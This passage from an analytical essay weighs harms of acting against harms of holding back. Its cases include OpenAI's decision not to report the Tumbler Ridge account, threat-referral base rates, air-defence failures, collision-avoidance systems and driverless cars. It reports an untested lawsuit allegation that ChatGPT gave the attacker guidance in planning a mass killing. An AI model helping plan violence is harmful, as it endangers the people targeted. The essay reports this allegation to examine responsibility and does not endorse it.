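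Even perfect prevalence figures would not show what happened to victims. Meta could have found out more by making the change first in randomly chosen regions, then asking people in all regions whether they had been threatened online, had changed their routines out of fear or had been attacked. Killings would probably still be too rare to show a difference between regions.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

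Sampling views does not help with a private conversation between one person and a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only one that knows about a threat, and its main choice is whether to tell anyone.

OpenAI faced that choice in June 2025 over the Tumbler Ridge account described earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the teenager's conversations had included scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the Canadian police, but the company's leadership overruled them. After OpenAI banned the account, the teenager opened another one. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

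On 10 February 2026, the account holder, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to the local secondary school, killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. Under the revised criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before OpenAI will consider a report. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. If it had finished before the attack, applying the new criteria to accounts it had already closed might have alerted the police to this one in time. O'Leary does not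 say whether anyone rechecked those accounts.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter dated April for not alerting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published five days after the letter's date, still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, but the company has changed how much evidence of that risk it needs. The policy is voluntary, and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats they find.

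In March, the mother of a 12-year-old girl who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a severe brain injury sued OpenAI in British Columbia. She alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" in planning a mass killing. Other victims and families have sued in California, and in September OpenAI asked the court there to dismiss dozens of their claims, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia. Days later, the province announced its own suit in San Francisco (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a report to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused. No court has tested any of these allegations.

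The suits allege different kinds of harm. If ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, OpenAI's product contributed to harm by acting. The province mainly complains that the company stayed silent, which is a harm of omission. Anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it would need to know which account is true, but the conversations are not public. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand them over.

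### What could the police have done?

Anyone reading about the account now knows that an attack followed, which makes the warning look clearer than it was. In June 2025, nobody at OpenAI knew that an attack was eight months away or that the user would open a second account. But if the reports are accurate, the employees were alarmed enough at the time to recommend calling the police. How much weight that deserves depends on how often they made such recommendations. This was a strong warning if they made five a year, but it would have been hard to tell from the rest if they made 5,000.

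With a report, the police could have visited the home, talked to the family, asked about guns or sought a mental health assessment. They could also have found nothing to act on. The Next Web points out that nobody can know whether the RCMP would have acted, or whether Canadian law would have let it intervene on the basis of a chatbot conversation. Removing a gun in June might still have made a difference in February, but a single conversation with an officer might not have.

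OpenAI argues that the victims' cases should be moved to Canada because they involve "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools". Those institutions would also have had to respond if the company had reported the threat. How many people would have lived if it had done so depends heavily on what others would have done, and is a separate question from the company's responsibility for not reporting.

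The province states in its filing that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is hard to dispute, because it is true whether the chance was 1% or 90%. If a report had a one in ten chance of preventing all eight deaths, the expected harm of not making it was 0.8 deaths. If the chance was one in two, the expected harm was four deaths. On present evidence, the expected harm could be anywhere from close to zero to eight deaths.

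### Ten planners among ten million users

Reporting more people would catch more attackers, but it would also send the police to many people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack. Its software detects nine of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Human reviewers then report six of the nine planners and 1% of the other flagged users, or about 100 people.

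| | Planners | Other users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Reported to police | 6 | about 100 | 1 in 18 |

The software wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless users, but more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 1.1 million. Human review makes the remaining flags far more likely to be correct, but reviewers also dismiss the flags on three people who were planning attacks. The Tumbler Ridge account is a similar case if its owner was already planning an attack in June 2025.

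Whether the company should report all 10,000 people the software flags depends on what the police can do. Suppose an attack is as bad as 10,000 needless police visits, and the police stop one in five attackers who are reported to them. Reporting a person is then worthwhile if the risk that they will attack is above about one in 2,000. The average risk among the people flagged is higher than that, so on these figures the company should report them all, which would prevent 1.8 attacks and lead to 10,000 needless visits.

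But police who receive 10,000 reports cannot investigate each one as carefully as they would investigate 100. If they stopped only one attack in 50, the break-even risk would rise to about one in 200, and reporting everyone would prevent 0.18 attacks. Reporting only the 106 people chosen by the reviewers would prevent 1.2 attacks if the police could still stop one in five. Human review can therefore save lives if police time is scarce enough, even though reviewers leave out some people who are planning attacks.

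A company would struggle to fill in this table with real numbers. One planner remains among almost ten million unflagged users, so a random audit would almost certainly miss that person. Even if the company knew that its software had caught nine of ten planners, the true detection rate could plausibly be anything from 56% to more than 99%.

The company would learn more by starting from attacks. After each one, it could check whether the attacker had an account, whether the software flagged it and what the reviewers decided. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account roughly this way. If 12 of a year's attackers had used the chatbot, and the software had flagged five of them and reviewers had reported two of those five, the company would know that it had missed ten, seven because the software didn't flag them and three because reviewers chose not to report them. It still wouldn't know how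 many of those ten attacks a report would have stopped.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Its post said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many conversations the referrals came from, which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

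Without those figures, the number of lives saved could be almost anything. If 1% of 200 people would otherwise have attacked someone and the police stopped half of them, the referrals prevented one attack. If 20% would have, the referrals prevented 20 attacks. If none would have attacked anyone, the company caused 200 needless investigations. A higher total next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have caught a larger share of the people planning attacks, lowered its threshold for referrals or gained users.

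OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. He would have been arrested on about 20 June, so this referral was apparently not one of the 200 from the third quarter.

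Anthropic has also reported a user. According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), its software flagged the conversations of a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An employee reviewed the conversations and judged the threat credible, and the company informed local police, who arrested her. She faces a felony charge for making a written threat.

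An arrest shows that the police took a report seriously, but not that an attack was coming. The Florida charge does not depend on one, since the alleged crime is the threat itself. OpenAI's report in the Brazilian case may well have protected a child, but nobody can observe what the father would have done without it.

Better evidence would come from comparing people who were barely reported with people who narrowly escaped it. OpenAI says it assesses serious cases using "structured criteria". If these produce a score, researchers could compare cases just above and just below the cutoff for reporting, as the Stanford study did with hospital alerts. At 200 referrals a quarter, murders would be far too rare to compare, but arrests for assault or weapons offences might be common enough.

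OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to specific figures on referrals. It already publishes some such counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, but not their outcomes.

### The cost of being reported

A fair count also has to include the harm done to people who were never a danger. In the invented example, staff read the private conversations of about 10,000 of them. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access and work under confidentiality rules, which lowers the risk of a leak but does not make the conversations private again. Companies could publish how many conversations their staff read and then dismissed. Surveys could ask users how much extra protection from violence would make that intrusion acceptable,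 which accuracy figures cannot show.

Being wrongly reported is much worse. A police visit can frighten a family, lead to someone losing a job or end in violence. If the Brazilian farmer is innocent, he lost 54 days of freedom. His lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which could make it harder to tell a plan from a fantasy that the chatbot had encouraged.

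Measuring this harm would require police forces to tell companies or independent researchers what happened after each referral, including any visits, detentions, injuries and charges later dropped. Classifying the results would still take judgement, because a visit that uncovers no plot may have been needless, or it may have persuaded someone to abandon a plot.

Companies can also take milder steps than calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A parent may know at once that the alarming text was a short story. If a mistaken alert to a parent is a tenth as bad as a needless police visit, and an alert is just as likely to stop an attack, then it is worth sending when the risk of an attack is about one in 20,000, compared with one in 2,000 for calling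 the police. The threshold for alerting parents should be higher than one in 20,000 if they are less able than the police to stop an attack.

The harm that is hardest to see is the harm to people who stop confiding in a chatbot. The Florida woman told police that she had used Claude like a "diary". Others with violent thoughts, including many who would never have acted on them, may read about her arrest and keep those thoughts to themselves. They would lose any help the chatbot might have offered. OpenAI, for example, says it trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and direct people to support. The company would also get fewer warnings. If three of the nine planners it detects stopped mentioning their plans, the software would detect only six.

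A company could test whether warnings discourage users from mentioning violent or suicidal thoughts by randomly varying how prominently it tells them that staff may read their conversations and contact the police. It could compare how often people in each group mention such thoughts, and ask volunteers from each group whether they had sought help elsewhere. A drop would be less worrying if people were talking to a friend or a doctor instead.

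## How should rare disasters be counted in air defence and collision avoidance?

OpenAI's staff had time to debate whether to report the Tumbler Ridge account, but an air-defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. Attacks are rare, an error in either direction can kill hundreds of people, and attackers change their methods once they learn what the defenders let through. Most methods that work for sepsis alerts therefore fail here. There are too few attacks to compare death rates, and an audit of the times a crew held fire will rarely find a miss. The best evidence comes from official inquiries into single disasters, some of which can use data recorded second by second.

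### Two failures to fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the USS Stark, an American frigate patrolling the Persian Gulf, and killed 37 of its crew. The US Navy (2018) has released its inquiry into the attack with the opinions and most of the recommendations blacked out. The Stark never fired a weapon, although its radar was tracking the fighter and another ship had been reporting the fighter's position every few minutes. When the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a warning. The officer in charge of the ship's weapons assumed the aircraft would fly past and told him to wait. About two minutes later the fighter turned towards the Stark, and nobody noticed until about the time it fired.

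The ship had a gun that could shoot down missiles automatically, but it stayed in stand-by throughout, and its operator had gone to the toilet. The rules of engagement, which set out when a unit may use force, already allowed the crew to act on a threat and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." But the crew underestimated the risk.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 would have lived if the gun had been on. The first missile failed to explode, but it did more damage than the second because it carried burning fuel further into the ship. Shooting down only the second would probably have saved fewer people than shooting down only the first.

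At Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991, nobody chose to hold fire. An Iraqi Scud, a ballistic missile, hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles was supposed to protect the area but never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the failure to a rounding error in the battery's clock. The computer used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and ignored anything outside that area. The error grew for as long as the system ran:

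| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Patriot battery's search area would no longer contain an incoming Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Army officials had seen data showing the problem two weeks before the attack, and had warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

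The data came from Israel, whose commanders had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided not to, because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. As a result, they lacked information that might have revealed a failure they had not foreseen.

### Two mistaken targets

Less than 14 months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) explains how the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used. An operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport, so he detected a military identification code that probably came from an aircraft on the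 ground. Other crew members then reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft.

The ship's radar and weapons system, Aegis, had correctly shown the airliner climbing the whole time. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it harmless. This is the closest comparison available, but the Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

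Recorded data also showed that the first official account was wrong. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff initially said that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the inquiry found that it had been climbing inside it. Without the ship's data tapes, the crew's memories might have made the decision look much more reasonable than it was.

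During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries made the same kind of mistake with much more automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the batteries engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas they defended, none of which caused any harm. But they also fired on two allied aircraft they had mistaken for missiles, killing three airmen. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was the enemy's.

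The base rate of enemy missiles was extremely low, with allied aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The batteries shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet two of the 11 targets in these incidents were friendly. A sepsis alert that was right nine times out of 11 would be remarkably good, but its false alarms would be much less likely to kill someone than those of an air defence battery.

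One of the two aircraft was a British Tornado. Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report* reports an official finding that the Tornado's identification transponder was faulty and that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The Defense Science Board put more of the blame on the wider system. Identification equipment had performed badly in many earlier exercises, batteries shared little information with other units, and the Army had trained operators to trust largely automatic software.

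### Did fixing one error cause the other?

| Incident | Error | Deaths | Role of automation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Did not fire | 37 | Automatic gun left in stand-by | Revised rules of engagement |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Shot down an airliner | 290 | Correct data, misreported by the crew | Plans for new displays and psychological tests for operators |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Did not fire | 28 | Clock error hid the missile | Corrected software and an endurance test |
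| Patriot, 2003 | Shot down two allied aircraft | 3 | Mostly automatic operation | Advice to give operators more control |

There is good evidence that the response to the Stark contributed to the Vincennes disaster. The revised rules emphasised that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them, and the US Department of Defense inquiry lists "The Stark incident" among 16 reasons for the captain's decision to fire. The new rules were not the only cause of the 290 deaths, since the gun battle, warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend and the mistaken F-14 report also contributed. The Stark's captain and weapons officer were reprimanded and left the Navy (Los Angeles Times, *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*), but nobody on the Vincennes was disciplined (Los Angeles Times, *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*).

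Correcting the clock at Dhahran involved no such trade-off, because a battery with an accurate clock can hit more missiles without shooting at more friendly aircraft. The effect of the response to the 2003 shootdowns is less clear. Commanders stopped crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. That could let missiles through in a heavy attack, which the automatic mode was meant for, but Iraq launched too few missiles to show whether it would.

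If only deaths counted, the threshold described earlier would have required a captain in the Gulf to be at least 89% sure before firing. That figure assumes 290 deaths if he is wrong to fire and 37 if he is wrong to wait. It would be higher for someone who gives more weight to harm they cause than to harm they allow. But publishing such a threshold would help attackers. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs noted that an attacking pilot would probably prefer to fly in a civilian air corridor if that confused the target. If ships stopped firing at aircraft in these corridors, more attackers would fly in them, and past miss rates would no longer apply.

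### Mistaken shots in 2024 and 2026

Official statements since then have documented more shots at friendly aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment in a report published a year later.

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during fighting with Iran, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US military's Middle East headquarters, blamed Kuwaiti air defences. Air Data News relayed later press reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If so, the incident is better evidence about how pilots identify targets than about missile batteries.

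On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, amid Iranian drone and missile threats. The pilot ejected. The military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, 2026), and an investigation is under way (The New Voice of Ukraine, *CENTCOM confirms American F-16 that crashed near Strait of Hormuz was downed*, 2026).

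Misses get less explanation than mistaken firings. Al-Monitor (2026) mentions that a fourth American soldier died of injuries from a separate Iranian attack over the weekend before the F-15E losses, but it does not say whether anyone tried to stop that attack, or could have. Officials explained who had fired when three aircraft were lost, although no one died, while the fatal attack appeared in half a sentence. A count based on such statements would make firing look like the more dangerous error, whether or not it was.

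### One airliner in 50 years

The four older incidents show how much a single event can change the comparison. Failures to fire killed 65 people, and mistaken shots killed 293, of whom 290 were on Flight 655. If that flight were left out, holding fire would look far more dangerous than firing.

Suppose a navy is choosing between two policies. Under the cautious policy, five sailors a year die in attacks that a quicker response would have stopped. Under the quick policy, nobody dies in attacks, but the navy has a 2% chance each year of shooting down an airliner with 290 people on board.

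| Over ten years | Cautious policy | Quick policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 50 | 58 |
| Deaths if no airliner is hit (82% likely) | 50 | 0 |
| Deaths if one airliner is hit (17% likely) | 50 | 290 |

The quick policy is slightly worse on average, but there is an 82% chance that after ten years it will appear to have saved 50 lives. The two policies lead to the same number of expected deaths when the yearly risk of a disaster is 1.7%. After ten years without a disaster, the yearly risk could still be as high as 26%, and the navy would need more than 170 disaster-free years to be reasonably confident that it was below 1.7%. The navy would do better to publish the expected deaths under several plausible risks than to assume the risk is zero because no disaster has happened.

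### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they can reveal a change in risk much sooner. Less than four weeks before the Vincennes fired, another American ship, the USS Halyburton, repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. A British Airways crew answered, turned as the ship instructed and almost hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. Nobody died, but the incident showed that confusion between warships and airliners was already dangerous.

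Suppose crews wrongly label 400 friendly aircraft as hostile each year and fire on two of them. A new display halves the number of wrong labels. The navy could easily detect a fall from 400 wrong labels to 200, but a fall from two shootdowns to one could be chance. Judging the display by wrong labels, however, assumes that crews will still fire on one in 200 of the aircraft they mislabel. If they trust the new display more and fire on one in 100, they will still fire on two aircraft a year and kill as many people as before.

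Simulations can supply the missing attacks. Engineers could replay the flight paths of 41,000 friendly sorties, add thousands of simulated missiles and count both kinds of error at different settings. Unlike in a war, they would know what every object was. Crews can also take part. After the Vincennes disaster, the US commander for the region recommended using simulated battles to measure how overload and stress affected people.

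But a simulation tests only what its designers think to include. The Patriot's designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place, and any test based on that expectation would have shown the clock working well. Opponents who are free to invent their own tactics make a simulation harder to pass, but they may still think differently from a real enemy.

### How many lives does an interception save?

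When a battery destroys a missile in flight, someone has to estimate what the missile would have done. The usual method is to project where it would have landed, count the people there, and estimate how many would have died given the warhead, the buildings and how many people had taken shelter. Israel's Iron Dome projects the landing point before it fires, and normally lets a rocket fall if it is heading for open ground.

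A simpler estimate starts from the rockets that get through. If those rockets are as deadly as the intercepted ones would have been, then

lives saved = deaths × p/(1 − p)

where p is the share of threatening rockets that the defence destroys. If two people die from rockets that get through, the result depends almost entirely on p:

| Share destroyed | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 |
| 59% | 3 |
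| 75% | 6 |
| 90% | 18 |

These rates are close to those in the real dispute over Iron Dome. Israeli officials put its success rate in the 2014 Gaza war at about 90%. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from images of smoke trails that the interceptors destroyed 5% of warheads or fewer. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian researcher who compared rocket damage and casualties across several conflicts, estimated in 2018 that the rate was 59% to 75% and that the system had prevented three to six deaths.

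Chance adds further uncertainty because the estimate rests on only two deaths. The same rockets could plausibly have killed anywhere from zero to seven people, so even if the 90% is right, the number of lives saved could be anywhere from about two to 65. These estimates also describe a population with sirens and shelters. If people shelter less because they trust the interceptors, each rocket that gets through will kill more of them, and the formula will give a higher estimate of lives saved.

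The argument over Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War was about what counts as a success. President George H. W. Bush said during the war that Patriots had stopped 41 of 42 Scuds. But a Patriot can hit a Scud without destroying its warhead, which may then explode on the city below. Some Scuds broke up in flight, which made it harder to tell the warhead from the debris. A review by Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that later analyses concluded the system might have missed every Scud.

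The 9% figure includes only successes that could be demonstrated. The true success rate could have been higher, but the American batteries had no recorders that could have shown it.

### Saves that investigators can reconstruct

It is much easier to know what would have happened to a fighter diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is about to become unavoidable, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

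Its designers followed three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting the system's purpose last seems to reflect the view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but it also has a practical justification. Pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch the system off if it kept interrupting them, so it intervenes only when almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up.

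That delay also makes its successes easier to verify. Investigators can take the speed, height and dive angle from the flight recorder, check whether the pilot was moving the controls, and calculate where the aircraft would have gone without the automatic pull-up. They don't have to account for how an enemy would respond to the defence, because the ground does not respond. In one training flight in 2016, a student blacked out during a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up. He might conceivably have woken in time without it, but he had only seconds left.

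By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. Pilots have still died in F-16 crashes since 2014, and the Air Force cannot work out from a list of saves what share of preventable crashes the system prevents. It would also have to check, for each crash, whether the system was fitted and switched on and whether a pull-up could have worked. If all of this was true of three crashes, and there were 12 saves, the system's success rate would be 80%. Engineers can use data from the same recorders to study both missed and needless pull-ups.

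### Cars that brake for nothing

Automatic emergency braking does a similar job in cars, but investigators rarely reconstruct individual saves. The evidence comes instead from comparing very large numbers of cars with and without the system. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that it roughly halved the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle in front. Most of the people who avoided a crash cannot be identified, but the reduction is better established than the number of lives saved by any missile defence, because rear-end collisions are so common.

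Needless braking can also cause crashes if the driver behind cannot stop in time. The US road safety regulator has investigated nearly three million Hondas after drivers complained that their cars had braked for no reason. Complaints probably miss most cases, since a driver who is startled but unhurt has little reason to contact a regulator. Manufacturers could estimate the number of cases better by recording every activation and having people review video from a random sample.

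The regulator's 2024 rule requires tests for both errors. A car must brake for vehicles and pedestrians, but must not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when it passes between two parked cars. Such tests can reveal a bad design but are unlikely to reveal a rare fault. A car that passes ten runs without braking needlessly could still do so up to 26% of the time, for the same reason that ten years without shooting down an airliner is weak evidence of safety.

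Researchers can use crash records to account for both failures to brake and unnecessary braking in one figure, if they also count the cars that are hit from behind. Suppose 100,000 cars without a collision avoidance system run into the vehicle in front 1,000 times a year and are hit from behind 1,000 times. With the system, the first number falls to 500 and the second rises to 1,050, so the net benefit is 450 fewer crashes a year. Researchers can measure this without deciding which of the 1,050 crashes happened because a car braked unnecessarily.

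## Comparing action and restraint before deployment

Researchers could count the crashes that automatic braking prevented and caused because the cars were already on the road. Whoever decides whether to introduce a new system has much less evidence, and often answers to people who disagree about how to count harm. Those people can still agree on how to set out the comparison. They disagree mostly about how much weight to give harms that the system causes, and how much evidence an estimate needs before it counts.

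### Setting out both sides

Suppose a hospital group is deciding whether to switch on a sepsis alert. The group first names the comparator, which is the care its patients get now. Someone already watches for sepsis on every ward, so a ward where nobody does would be the wrong comparator, though the company selling the alert might prefer it.

The hospitals then list the harms of both choices for the same people over the same period, here the 100,000 patients they expect to admit next year. If the alert stays off, some patients it would have saved will die. If it is turned on, others may die because of needless antibiotics, nurses called away by false alarms, or less attention to patients it does not flag.

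Each estimate should be a range, for example 20 to 120 deaths prevented by the alert and 5 to 15 caused by it. The hospitals must also state how much worse they think it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and who chose that weight. The company should not choose it, because a low weight makes the alert look better and helps sales. A hospital board that consults patients has a better claim to choose it, since patients bear both kinds of harm.

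The table shows deaths prevented minus deaths caused, after multiplying the deaths caused by the weight.

| Weight on a death the alert causes | Least favourable estimates | Most favourable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all deaths count equally) | 5 | 115 |
| 2 | −10 | 110 |
| 3 | −25 | 105 |

Anyone who counts all deaths equally would switch the alert on, because it prevents more deaths than it causes even on the least favourable estimates. Someone who gives double weight to deaths caused would agree if the alert prevents more than 30 deaths. They disagree only if the true number is at the bottom of the range, so evidence that it is above 30 could settle the matter.

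If no trial has compared wards with and without the alert, people who count only what a comparison can show would replace the 20 with zero. The alert could then do net harm even at equal weights. But the upper end would still be 120, so they would have good reason to run a trial.

The hospitals should also decide in advance what results would lead them to change or withdraw the system. They might lower the alert threshold if an audit of patients without alerts finds too many missed cases, and raise it if nurses stop acknowledging most alerts. They might withdraw the system if more patients die on wards that have it than on similar wards that don't. A plan that lists only reasons to switch the alert off would push the hospitals towards silencing it after every bad outcome. Deciding early also makes it harder to explain away a bad result once people's reputations depend on the system.

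The comparison should also include the harm from delay. At the middle of both ranges, the alert prevents 70 deaths a year and causes 10, so each month without it results in five more deaths. A committee that spends six more months on paperwork should expect about 30 extra deaths, and should ask whether the paperwork is likely to improve the decision enough to make up for them.

### The cost of waiting for a nearly perfect car

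The best-known attempt to count the victims of delay concerns self-driving cars. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) describe a model they built at RAND, an American research organisation. The user enters assumptions about how much people will drive, how fast they will adopt self-driving cars, and how safe those cars will be at first and later. The model calculates annual road deaths with and without the cars, but does not predict whether the assumptions will come true.

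In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared two policies. One lets companies sell self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example:

| | Sell when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
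| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures and found none in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term. The results ranged from about equal deaths under the two policies to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting. In the short term, selling early usually but not always saved more lives.

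Very little of the gain comes from the first cars. If 40,000 people a year die on the roads, cars that are 10% safer and cover 5% of miles would save 200 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles would save 28,800. In RAND's example, the cars become nearly perfect at about the same time under both policies. The early policy does better mainly because people start buying the cars 20 years sooner, so many more are in use once they are very safe.

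The result depends heavily on how the cars learn. RAND thought it implausible that they would improve quickly without widespread use, but Waymo, a driverless taxi company, seems to have come close to doing that. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a finding that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. If such a small fleet can become that safe, a rule requiring cars to be 75% safer might delay them by much less than 20 years. But Waymo runs taxis in selected cities, and a car that its owner can take anywhere may need far more practice.

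Public reaction could also change the result. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit them. General Motors closed Cruise the following year. Kalra had warned in 2017 that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the best time to introduce driverless cars was probably when they were between "just better than average" and nearly perfect.

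Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up when RAND published the work. RAND says he had no influence on it. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can see how it changes under different assumptions.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

Actual crash data can now replace some of those assumptions. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its published rates imply roughly these totals:

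| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The human figures cover everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or tired. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because drivers fail to report about 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

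Waymo calculated these results itself, but independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported a similar finding in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes people would normally report, and they included only 22% of the 736 they examined from all companies. Other companies do not publish how far their driverless cars travel, so the result covers only Waymo.

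Whether the cars also prevent deaths is disputed. Zipper (2026) points out in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one every 64 million. American drivers drive about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo's record looks slightly worse.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that this compares deaths with cars involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, both cars have been in a fatal crash, but there is only one death. When each car is counted, human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, which makes Waymo's record slightly better than theirs. The writer's wife works for Google, but the arithmetic is correct.

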